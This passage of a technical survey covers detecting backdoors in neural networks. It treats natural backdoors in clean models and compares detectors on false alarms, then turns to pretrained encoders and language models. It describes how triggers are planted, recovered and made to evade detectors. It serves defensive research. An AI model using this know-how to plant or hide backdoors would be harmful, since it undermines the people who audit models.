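Some clean models have a class that is as easy to reach as a backdoor's target class, which makes a small perturbation weaker evidence of a backdoor. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary ImageNet model from a public collection. Stamping a patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of hummingbird photographs made the model label 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch showed a junco's eyes and beak, and nobody had planted it as a trigger. Researchers call such a weakness a natural backdoor.

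### Where natural backdoors come from

A classifier recognises a class by its features, and a strong feature can outweigh everything else in the image. Liu and colleagues recovered a trigger for the class "deer" from a clean CIFAR-10 model, and it looked like antlers. The aeroplane-shaped trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered from another CIFAR-10 model probably worked the same way.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, showed that universal perturbations behave like such features. They gave a VGG-19 network two inputs separately, then their sum, and compared the 1,000 raw class scores it produced each time. A correlation near 1 between one input's scores and the sum's scores means this input largely determines the network's response. They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs. In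 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and the correlations predicted that label in 96% of these cases.

When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to a photograph, the model's scores for the sum still had a correlation of 0.91 with its scores for the photograph alone. When they instead added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the photograph's scores fell to nearly zero. They concluded that the perturbation contains features of the target class and that the photograph acts as noise. Perturbations made for a single image did not behave this way, because they form the target's features only in combination with that image. As further support, they computed targeted universal perturbations from unrelated pictures, and these worked about as well as perturbations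 computed from the original training data.

A search for a targeted universal perturbation in a clean model is likely to find features of the target class. A planted trigger also acts as a strong feature of its target class, so finding such a perturbation does not alone show that a model was tampered with.

Natural backdoors also arise when two classes are very similar. One clean model from round 2 of the TrojAI programme classified artificial traffic signs, two of which were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. The trigger recovered for this pair resembled the target sign's symbol.

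A single pair like this can cause a false alarm. A model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs, so if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being this close, about 45% of such models would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

The training data can also contain an accidental shortcut, such as a background colour that appears mostly with one class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for evidence that natural backdoors come from the data. They computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still moved more than 70% of images into the target class, compared with the 10% expected from random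 guessing. Changing the training settings of one network weakened the triggers, but they still worked on about half the images or more.

These results suggest that the cause is mainly in the data, but they do not show that the shared features are accidental. A trigger resembling antlers would also work on many networks, because antlers are a real feature of deer.

Finally, a class can look suspicious by chance. With 1,283 classes, random variation alone could account for the 23 labels that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged in the YouTube Face model. False triggers are also more likely when the defender has few images. In round 4, TrojAI supplied two to five clean images instead of 10 to 20, which made it easy to find patterns that worked on all of them without being real triggers. The detector ABS, which uses the behaviour of individual neurons to choose likely target classes before searching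 for a patch, flagged 355 of the 504 clean models in that round.

### How common they are

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers, and searched them for natural counterparts of known backdoor attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made a VGG-16 network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A trigger planted in another ImageNet model was larger, covering 4.6% of the image.

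They searched 20 CIFAR-10 models for several types of trigger, trying five or six random target classes per model. The table shows the highest success rate found in each model, averaged over the 20 models.

| Type of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% |
| Half of the image replaced by features of another class | 99.95% |
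| Slight warping of the image | 31.50% |

The result for half-replaced images is unsurprising, and a person might no longer assign such an image to its original class. Small patches matter more for the detectors discussed so far. Even in the most resistant of the 20 models, a patch worked on 75.89% of images.

However, not all of the 315 findings are false alarms. Tao and colleagues counted any pattern no larger than the planted trigger it imitated, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose mask is unusually small for that model, and no class stands out if all of them are easy to reach. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the natural backdoors.

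TrojAI gives a better measure of false alarms. On round 2, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the 552 clean models, or 60%, and about two thirds of the models backdoored with polygon triggers. A positive result was therefore weak evidence that someone had tampered with a model.

Searching only for very small triggers would reduce the false alarms but miss many backdoors, because the planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it produced more than 400 false alarms.

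### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images correctly even when an attacker perturbs them by up to a chosen size, ε. IARPA introduced it in round 3 of TrojAI to move the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2 at comparable limits on trigger size. But it still flagged 208 of 504 clean models at a limit of 1,600 pixels, which Liu and colleagues chose to avoid missing too many backdoors.

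Tao and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different values of ε (in the L2 norm). At the smaller values, they found patches within their size limit that worked on more than 70% of images. At ε = 5, a working patch had to be much larger than the limit, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network.

Stronger adversarial training did not always give better protection. Triggers that changed an image's overall style had a 20% success rate at ε = 1 but 60% at ε = 3.

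One reason is that a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. A 22 by 22 pixel patch covers 1,452 colour values. If each changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm is 0.3 × √1,452, or about 11. This is more than twice the largest ε tested, so the network was never trained on changes this large.

### TABOR's penalties on implausible triggers

TABOR tries to avoid natural patterns by penalising triggers that are large, scattered, cover the main object or contain unnecessary parts. Guo and colleagues then score the recovered trigger for each class with

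A = log(*s*) + log(*r*) − log(*p*₁) − log(*p*₂) − log(*p*₃)

Here *s* is the share of the image that the trigger covers, and *r* measures how scattered the trigger is. *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the success rates of TABOR's checks, which are stamping the trigger on clean images, cropping it out and keeping only the important features, respectively. A lower score means the pattern more closely resembles a planted trigger.

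Suppose all three rates are 100% and the image is 32 by 32 pixels. A solid 8-by-8-pixel square away from the edge scores about −6.2, while 64 isolated pixels score −4.1. The score therefore favours the compact shape, but a natural pattern with the same shape and rates would also score about −6.2.

The junco patch would probably pass all of TABOR's tests. It is small and compact, it sits in a corner away from the hummingbird, and a junco's eyes and beak may well be enough for the model to predict "junco" without the rest of the image. TABOR's penalties can remove implausible shapes, but they cannot distinguish a plausible shape produced by a backdoor from one the model learned from clean data.

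The evidence on clean models is also limited, because Guo and colleagues tested only two, a traffic-sign model and an ImageNet model. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged the traffic-sign model, while TABOR flagged neither. A detector that flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time. In models with one planted backdoor, TABOR also typically flagged classes that nobody had attacked, so natural patterns evidently survived its penalties.

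### Comparing the trigger with the ordinary class difference

A simpler test for similar classes compares the trigger sizes needed in each direction. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) argues that if two classes are naturally close, moving images between them takes a trigger of about the same size in either direction. A planted backdoor makes only one direction easy. In the earlier worked example, the backdoored classifier's perturbation from B into A had size 0.3 and the reverse had size 6, a ratio of 20. In the clean classifier, the ratio was 1.

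The test is meant for backdoors between a particular pair of classes, on the assumption that natural features rarely move images from all classes at once. But Tao and colleagues found patches that did this in every CIFAR-10 model tested.

*EX-RAY* instead examines how the trigger works inside the network. Its method, symmetric feature differencing, takes a trigger that another detector has recovered for source class V and target class T:

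1. Find the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the two classes. Copying the T images' activations at these neurons into V images must make the network predict T, and copying in the other direction must make it predict V.
2. Find the set that separates V images from the same images with the trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, treat the trigger as natural.

Each set is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron (or feature map). The overlap test is

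sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where M₁ and M₂ are the masks from the first two steps and β is a threshold. Suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1), the overlap is 2, which is 100% of the smaller mask. If M₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is only 0.2, or 10%, and the trigger looks planted. Because the search for the masks can be unreliable, a second check tests whether each mask can also do the other's job.

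Copying in both directions matters because a trigger may work by suppressing features of V rather than adding features of T. In one clean model, the trigger resembled the target's central symbol, but the masks computed in a single direction had only one entry in common. The masks computed in both directions overlapped substantially.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to triggers recovered by ABS. The TrojAI rows cover polygon triggers, and the ImageNet row covers patches.

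| Models | Backdoors found, ABS | False alarms, ABS | Backdoors found, with *EX-RAY* | False alarms, with *EX-RAY* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 7 | 0 |

*EX-RAY* removes most false alarms but also discards some real backdoors. This is worthwhile when backdoors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 models were backdoored, then at the round 2 rates ABS alone would find 46 of them and raise about 375 false alarms. With *EX-RAY*, it would find 36 and raise about 33. Adding *EX-RAY* to Neural Cleanse reduced false alarms on round 2 from 332 to 73, but also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127.

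In one backdoored model, the two signs differed mainly in that one had a red border and the other a white one, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. The trigger acted through many of the same neurons as the red border, so the method wrongly classified it as natural. In one clean model, the two signs were so alike that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The recovered trigger therefore did not need to resemble the difference between them, and the method wrongly classified it as planted.

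An attacker can exploit this weakness by training the trigger to produce activations like those of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this at several strengths. They could still detect the backdoored model, but they also flagged 20% of clean models at a strength that reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 88%. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, its accuracy was 82% and they flagged 65% of clean models.

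### Separating benign features before the search

Symmetric feature differencing checks a trigger after another detector has recovered it. BTI-DBF, introduced by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, tries to separate ordinary features from backdoor features before the search begins. It first looks for a mask *m* over the network's internal features *g*(*x*) that minimises

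L(*m* · *g*(*x*)) − L((1 − *m*) · *g*(*x*))

where L is the loss for predicting the correct label. The features selected by *m* should be enough to classify the image, and the remaining ones should be useless for that purpose. The method then searches for an input change that leaves the first group nearly unchanged and alters the second as much as possible. In principle, this should prevent the search from drawing antlers, because antlers would change the ordinary features.

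*BAN*, by a different team (Xu and colleagues), identifies a flaw in the first step. A mask scores better under the formula when the first loss is lower and the second is higher, and enlarging the mask tends to do both. Nothing limits the mask's size, so it can fill up with ones, which leaves no features in the backdoor group for the search to change. *BAN* corrects this by adding a penalty on the mask's size.

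Even when the first step works, the recovered trigger can be wrong. *REFINE* (2025) tested BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and found that it recovered a BadNets patch well. For a blended trigger, BTI-DBF returned a pattern significantly different from the real one, and a defence built on that pattern failed to clean the images. The test used backdoored models, so it does not show whether BTI-DBF reduces false alarms on clean ones. A clean model has no backdoor features to separate, but the optimisation will still divide its features into two groups and return a pattern.

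### False alarm or real weakness?

Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged some labels. Wang and colleagues regarded these labels as weak points that retraining can repair, and considered the warning useful to the model's user. Tao and colleagues compared natural backdoors to accidental flaws in software, which can be as dangerous as deliberate ones. An attacker with a copy of a clean model and a few images can compute a working trigger without poisoning anything. Many triggers transfer between networks, so a copy of a similar model may be enough.

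In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues treat the same findings as false alarms. They argue that natural backdoors inevitably result from differences between classes, and that a model's creators should not be blamed for them. In their view, a user should discard a model with a planted backdoor but can keep one with a natural backdoor and use it with care. They also compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which are useful only if false warnings are rare. All six researchers later worked with Tao on the paper that calls natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones.

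Guo and colleagues set natural backdoors aside for a different reason when they designed TABOR. They cited earlier work suggesting that ordinary defensive training removes most of them, and that their triggers are less reliable in the physical world. The tests on adversarially trained models cast doubt on the first claim. The second remains open, because Tao and colleagues altered their images digitally.

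Retraining can partly repair these models. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to resist their recovered triggers. The average size of a working trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted backdoors, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point for planted backdoors and 2.8 for natural ones. Tao and colleagues retrained one clean model on patches generated during training, which reduced the success rate of new patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. Triggers that imitated a sunrise style still worked on 73.28% of images, down from 89.87%.

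Other defenses work poorly against natural triggers. STRIP, which screens incoming images by overlaying other pictures on them, missed at least 20% of images with natural patch triggers in 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that a natural trigger consists of ordinary features, which blend with those of the overlaid pictures.

Whether a flagged clean model counts as a false alarm therefore depends on the defender's decision. For a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, it is a false alarm, and acting on it could mean rejecting an honest supplier. For someone deploying the model where attackers can alter its inputs, the weakness is real whatever its origin. But all 56 models that Tao and colleagues examined had at least one natural backdoor, so replacing a model for this reason alone would probably just introduce a different one. It is more practical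 to retrain the model or limit the harm its errors can cause. Liu and colleagues also suggest that publishers of models report how similar the classes are, so that users know which ones an attacker could most easily make the model confuse.

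## Backdoors that leave no small pixel perturbation

Neural Cleanse and similar detectors look for one small pattern of pixels that moves images from all other classes into the target class. But the target class may need as large a perturbation as any other class if the trigger is large or changes each image differently, or if the backdoor has few source classes or many targets. Newer methods therefore vary the perturbation's area and strength, search inside the network, or stop measuring size.

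### Large, blended and warping triggers

Large patches and blended pictures break the assumption that the trigger is small. Blending a picture into a 32 by 32 pixel image at 20% strength takes a mask of size 205 or so, compared with 16 for the white square. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, tested Neural Cleanse on 60 backdoored models for each combination of trigger and dataset. The table shows the share it detected:

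| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small white square | 90% | 100% | 63% |
| Large white square | 73% | 92% | 18% |
| Blended picture, more transparent | 58% | 93% | 80% |
| Blended picture, less transparent | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Warping of the image | 87% | 40% | 72% |
| Different trigger for each image | 20% | 67% | 7% |

Enlarging the square reduced detection on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, detection dropped sharply once the square was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, or 14% of the image. Blended triggers were often easier to find than their size suggests. In Xu and colleagues' tests for *BAN*, Neural Cleanse detected 59 of 60 models with blended triggers. As with the faint chessboard pattern, much less than the full trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor.

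Warping and style changes break a different assumption, that a single added pattern or mask can reproduce the trigger. Suppose a warp moves a row of four pixels one place to the right. It turns (0, 200, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 200, 0), a change of (0, −200, +200, 0), and turns (0, 0, 200, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 200), a change of (0, 0, −200, +200). The same warp changes the two rows differently, so no universal perturbation matches both. The pixel changes also depend on the image for colour filters and for quantisation, which reduces the number of colour levels.

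In the *BAN* tests, Neural Cleanse detected 34 of 60 models with warping triggers and 9 of 60 with quantisation triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes research that may help explain this partial success. Backdoored models' outputs often change little near images with the trigger, so a pattern that only roughly imitates the trigger may also work.

### Backdoors without one trigger, source or target

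Input-aware attacks break the assumption that one trigger works on all images. Neural Cleanse missed all 60 models backdoored this way in the *BAN* tests, although Universal Soldier detected all 15 in its original paper.

Source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes, violate the same assumption. Neural Cleanse had found only 16% of the chessboard backdoors with one source class. Xu and colleagues also tested 20 models whose triggers were both source-specific and different for each image, and Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none of them.

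A backdoor with many targets breaks the assumption that most classes are not targets. In the extreme case, called all-to-all, the trigger makes the model assign inputs from each class to the next class, so every class is a target and none stands out.

A backdoor may have no target class. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to work properly only when the trigger is present, to protect it against theft. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.13% with the trigger and 6.02% without it. Comparing classes cannot reveal such a trigger, but anyone who tests the network on ordinary images will notice its low accuracy.

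### Varying the region and the strength

A2P, the method that Wang, Shi and colleagues proposed, still perturbs pixels but does not assume that the trigger is small. It computes a separate perturbation for each image, without aiming at a class, and checks whether the wrong labels favour one class. For an image x with correct label y, it looks for the change δ that maximises

L(f(x + r·δ), y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

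Here L is the classification loss and r is a mask of zeros and ones marking the region that may change. The search starts with the whole image and a small ε, then concentrates on ever smaller regions with a larger ε:

1. Perturb the whole image by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. Record the share β of images whose label becomes wrong.
2. Look for a class whose average probability on the perturbed images is an outlier by the median absolute deviation. If there is one, report a backdoor and stop.
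3. Halve the region, keeping the pixels with the largest gradients.
4. Raise ε by κ × (β − the current share of wrong labels), where κ is a fixed step size. Repeat up to three times until the share is close to β again.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the region covers less than 3% of the image.

Suppose β is 0.9, and halving the region reduces the share of wrong labels to 0.6. If κ is 20 brightness levels, ε rises by 20 × 0.3 = 6, from 4 to 10. The strength must suit the region because a perturbation that is too weak does not activate the backdoor, while one that is too strong makes nearly every label wrong, even in a clean model. In a corner of 2 by 2 pixels, a patch backdoor became detectable only once the limit rose well above 8 levels. A blended backdoor was easy to detect at 8 levels only if the region was larger than 16 by 16 pixels.

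A2P detected 93% of the large patches on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% for Neural Cleanse, and 98% of the more transparent blends, compared with 58%. Its average detection rate over all six types of trigger was 12 to 15 percentage points higher on each dataset. But it found only 37% of the input-aware backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 13% on TinyImageNet.

Some of these misses come from the threshold. The AUC for input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 was 0.83, so backdoored models usually had higher scores than clean ones, but many did not reach the required anomaly index of 3.5. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 6.5 for GTSRB and 10 for TinyImageNet. A clean model has to pass the outlier test at every stage, so each stage adds a chance of a false alarm. This may be why they needed thresholds so far above the usual 2.

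### FeatureRE: a hyperplane in feature space

A trigger with no fixed form in the pixels may still have one inside the network. In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues proposed FeatureRE, a search based on this idea, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. A trigger works whatever else the image shows, so the features that represent it must override all the others.

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer outputs three numbers, and the third responds to the trigger. Three images with the trigger might produce (2, 5, 7), (4, 1, 7) and (3, 3, 7). These points all lie in the plane where the third number is 7. With more than three numbers, the plane becomes a hyperplane. Wang and colleagues found that in six CIFAR-10 networks, each backdoored by a different method, the outputs for most images with the trigger lay near such a hyperplane, while those for clean images did not.

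FeatureRE splits the network into a part A, which turns an image into features, and a part B, which turns features into a label. For each class k, it searches for a feature mask m and a trigger function F that minimise

L( B((1 − m)·a + m·t), k )

where a is the list of features of a clean image and t is the average of the masked features over the altered images F(x). The formula replaces the masked features of a clean image with the trigger's and measures how far the result is from class k. The search also has to respect three limits:

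- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁ keeps the altered image similar to the original.
- std(m·A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂ makes the masked features nearly the same for all altered images, so that they lie close to a hyperplane.
- ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃ keeps the mask small, by default at most 5% of the features.

F is a neural network that receives the whole image, so F can warp or recolour the image. If the replacement sends more than 80% of images into class k, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. The result for class k does not depend on the other classes, so one target class cannot mask another. In a test with all-to-all backdoors, FeatureRE detected 9 of 10 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones.

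The next table shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models each method detected with ten clean images per class. The last column gives the false alarms on 20 clean models.

| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warping | Input-aware | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
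| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

All five methods did well on patch backdoors, but only FeatureRE found most of the other backdoors. Its accuracy fell considerably with fewer than ten images per class, probably because F can fit so few images without learning a general trigger.

FeatureRE repairs a model by reversing the sign of the activations in the mask. In the developers' tests on colour filters, warping and input-aware triggers, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 0.26%. Xu and colleagues later confirmed the effect for warping, but found that a patch trigger still worked on 99.79% of images after the repair.

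### UNICORN: a search over transformations

The same team generalised the search in Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*. They assume that every trigger is a fixed pattern in some representation of the image, though not necessarily in its pixels. If φ converts an image into that representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the image with the trigger is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

This is the formula of Neural Cleanse with φ added. For a patch, φ leaves the image as it is.

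Suppose φ represents a two-pixel image by the average of its pixels and their difference (the first minus the second), and the trigger sets the difference to 40. The image (100, 100) has an average of 100, so it becomes (120, 80). The image (50, 90) has an average of 70, so it becomes (90, 50). The pixels change by (+20, −20) in the first case and (+40, −40) in the second, so no single pixel perturbation describes the trigger, but in φ's representation it always replaces the difference with 40.

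The defender doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to imitate φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern. It minimises the loss for the suspected target class under four constraints:

1. Converting a clean image and converting it back must return almost the same image.
2. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
3. The altered image must have a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.85 to the original.
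4. The features affected by the trigger must produce the target class even when combined with the remaining features of a different clean image.

The fourth constraint uses the same property as FeatureRE's hyperplane. Without this constraint, the recovered triggers' average success rate over eight attacks fell from 94% to 65% on one CIFAR-10 network. The search then tends to find transformations that disturb the image without using the backdoor.

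Wang and colleagues measured how often recovered triggers worked on new images for another CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% | 99.6% |
| Blended picture | 91% | 99.7% |
| Colour filters, average of three | 68% | 96% |
| Warping | 62% | 99.95% |
| Quantisation | 56% | 99.3% |

These figures are for models with known backdoors, so they do not show how well the method separates backdoored models from clean ones. Two neural networks that can transform the whole image may also find a working pattern in a clean model, especially if that model has natural backdoors.

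### BAN: noise on the neurons

BAN perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. A neuron normally multiplies its inputs h by weights w, adds a bias b and applies a nonlinear function σ. BAN changes this to

σ((1 + δ)·w·h + (1 + ξ)·b)

and chooses δ and ξ for every neuron, up to a maximum ε, to make the network's errors on clean images as large as possible. A neuron with an input of 3, a weight of 2 and a bias of 1 passes the value 7 to σ. Raising both the weight and the bias by 30% increases this to 9.1.

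In a clean network, the noise spreads the errors over many classes. In a backdoored one, a simple way to increase the errors is to strengthen the backdoor neurons, which sends images to the target class. BAN therefore depends on clean images activating those neurons at least slightly. In the earlier example with the score *a* + 20*τ*, *τ* is 0 for all clean images, so raising the weight from 20 to 26 has no effect.

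Because the effect varied between runs, Xu and colleagues added a second step. They use the size-limited mask they had developed to correct BTI-DBF to separate ordinary from backdoor features, and keep only the backdoor features. If the noisy network then assigns most images to one class, BAN reports a backdoor with that class as its target. For all-to-all backdoors, they propose checking the predictions for each class separately.

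BAN does not need a separate search for each class, and it took 56 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 298 seconds for FeatureRE. The following table shows the combined results for three architectures on CIFAR-10, with each figure out of 60 models.

| Method | Patch | Blended | Warping | Input-aware | Quantisation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
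| TABOR | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN detected many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but UNICORN also flagged a third of the clean models. FeatureRE found 62% of the input-aware backdoors, compared with 95% in its developers' tests.

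Both methods were worse than Neural Cleanse at finding ordinary patches. Xu and colleagues attribute this to patches changing the late features less than other triggers do. When they gave the final layer only the supposed backdoor features, its average loss on the correct labels was 0.26 for a patch model and more than 2.2 for warping, input-aware and quantisation models. A search designed for strong backdoor features can therefore overlook a patch. A defender who does not know the type of trigger would do better to run Neural Cleanse as well.

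BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF detected all 20 models whose triggers were both source-specific and different for each image. FeatureRE, UNICORN and the older methods detected none of them.

### The smallest perturbation in latent space

Iwahana and colleagues also used the distances they had measured in the latent representation, just before the final layer, to detect backdoors. Let x̂ᵢ be the representation of clean image i, and wₖ the final layer's weights for class k. Leaving out the biases, as they do, the smallest vector s that moves every image into class k minimises

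½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Each condition requires class k to score at least as high as class j for one image. For each j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so with ten classes and 2,500 images, the 22,500 conditions reduce to nine.

Suppose there are two classes, wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4), and class k is 10 points behind on the hardest image. The vector s then has to satisfy 3s₁ + 4s₂ ≥ 10. The shortest solution is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

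The method flags a class if its value is more than 2 standard deviations below the mean for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or more than 3.5 for TinyImageNet. With these thresholds, it identified the right class in all 18 backdoored models. On each dataset, the input-aware attack produced the most extreme value of the six attacks. Neural Cleanse had failed completely on the same type of trigger in the *BAN* tests, so a backdoor with no small universal perturbation in the pixels can still have a very small one near the output.

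The thresholds need to be set carefully, because a threshold of −2 would have caused a false alarm on the clean TinyImageNet model, whose lowest class was at −2.45. Iwahana and colleagues report only one clean model per dataset in this comparison, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Their method also assumes a single target class, and they leave multiple targets to future research.

They also use the vector to repair the network, retraining it to give the correct label even after they add the vector to the representation. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 2.4%.

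### MM-BD: no perturbation size at all

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, dropped both the trigger search and the clean images. For each class k, their method looks for the input x with the largest margin, meaning the class's lead over its closest rival:

max over x of [ sₖ(x) − the highest sⱼ(x) among the other classes ]

where sₖ(x) is the raw score for class k. The search starts from several random inputs, follows the gradient and keeps the largest margin. An outlier test then compares the classes.

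The earlier two-class example shows why a backdoor affects this number. If *a* ranges from −6 to 6, each class of the clean model can lead by at most 6. In the backdoored model, the lead of class A is *a* + 20*τ*, which reaches 26 when *a* is 6 and *τ* is 1, while class B can still lead by only 6. The result does not depend on how the attacker inserts the trigger or which classes it works on. But the backdoor must have a high attack success rate, and a test that compares classes can still miss all-to-all backdoors.

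MM-BD did poorly in the larger benchmark by Yu and colleagues, and its success depended on the network architecture. On CIFAR-10 models with patches of various sizes, colours and positions, it found 28 of 32 backdoors in EfficientNet models but 2 of 32 in GoogLeNet models. The margin evidently carries information about backdoors, but ordinary differences between classes can hide that information.

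### Results from 2026 and the limits of detection

That benchmark is the broadest recent comparison of these methods. On traffic signs, where Yu and colleagues used ten attacks and six architectures, it gave these results:

| Method | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 54% | 13% |
| FeatureRE | 37% | 14% |
| MM-BD | 41% | 18% |
| DFBScanner | 99% | 0% |

FeatureRE detected 8 of 10 warping backdoors on traffic signs in its developers' tests, with no false alarms. Those tests used only one architecture, so they may have overstated how well the method works on unfamiliar networks. Yu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD for each combination of architecture and dataset, so poorly chosen thresholds do not explain the two methods' low detection rates.

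DFBScanner, which relies on example models, also detected all 120 all-to-all models in a separate test. It compares the whole set of class scores with those of clean models, so it doesn't need one class to stand out.

The benchmark does not include A2P, UNICORN, BAN or the latent-space method. The evidence for A2P, BAN and the latent-space method therefore comes mainly from their developers. Even a detector that catches every known attack could not rule out a backdoor. Attackers can design backdoors to evade detectors, and theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method.

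## Vision-language models, encoders and language models

Most of the detectors described so far search, for each class, for a perturbation that moves inputs into that class, then look for a class that stands out. This method doesn't directly apply to image encoders, which have no classes, or to language models, which can output any text. Detectors for encoders and for CLIP, which matches images with captions, still compute universal perturbations of the pixels. The counterpart in text is a fixed sequence of words that works on any input. Recent scanners for large language models now mostly look for the attacker's output or for traces of the poisoned training data, instead of using gradients to search for such a sequence.

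### DECREE: encoders without classes

An image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Few organisations can afford to train a large encoder, so many download one and train a small classifier on top of it. If an attacker has backdoored the encoder, every image with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a picture or caption the attacker chose. A classifier built on the encoder can inherit the backdoor even if its own training data are clean.

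Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, first tried using Neural Cleanse to scan classifiers trained on a backdoored encoder. The backdoor's target was a picture of the digit 1 from a set of house numbers. The anomaly index was 2.18 for a classifier of house-number digits, but only 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs, neither of which has a class for the target. A defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's target to detect the backdoor this way.

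Their own method, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. It relies on a difference they measured between the embeddings of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using average cosine similarity:

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE looks for the smallest mask *m*, with a pattern, that makes the embeddings of many images coincide:

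minimise |m|, subject to an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between the embeddings of the altered images

A solution always exists, because a mask that covers everything makes all the images identical. DECREE therefore judges an encoder by how much of the image the mask has to cover. It divides the mask's L1 norm by the largest value it could have, and reports a backdoor if the ratio is below 0.1. For a 32 by 32 pixel image, this threshold corresponds to an L1 norm of about 102, or a solid patch of about 10 by 10 pixels. DECREE needs only one search per encoder, and it uses a fixed threshold because there are no other classes to compare the result with.

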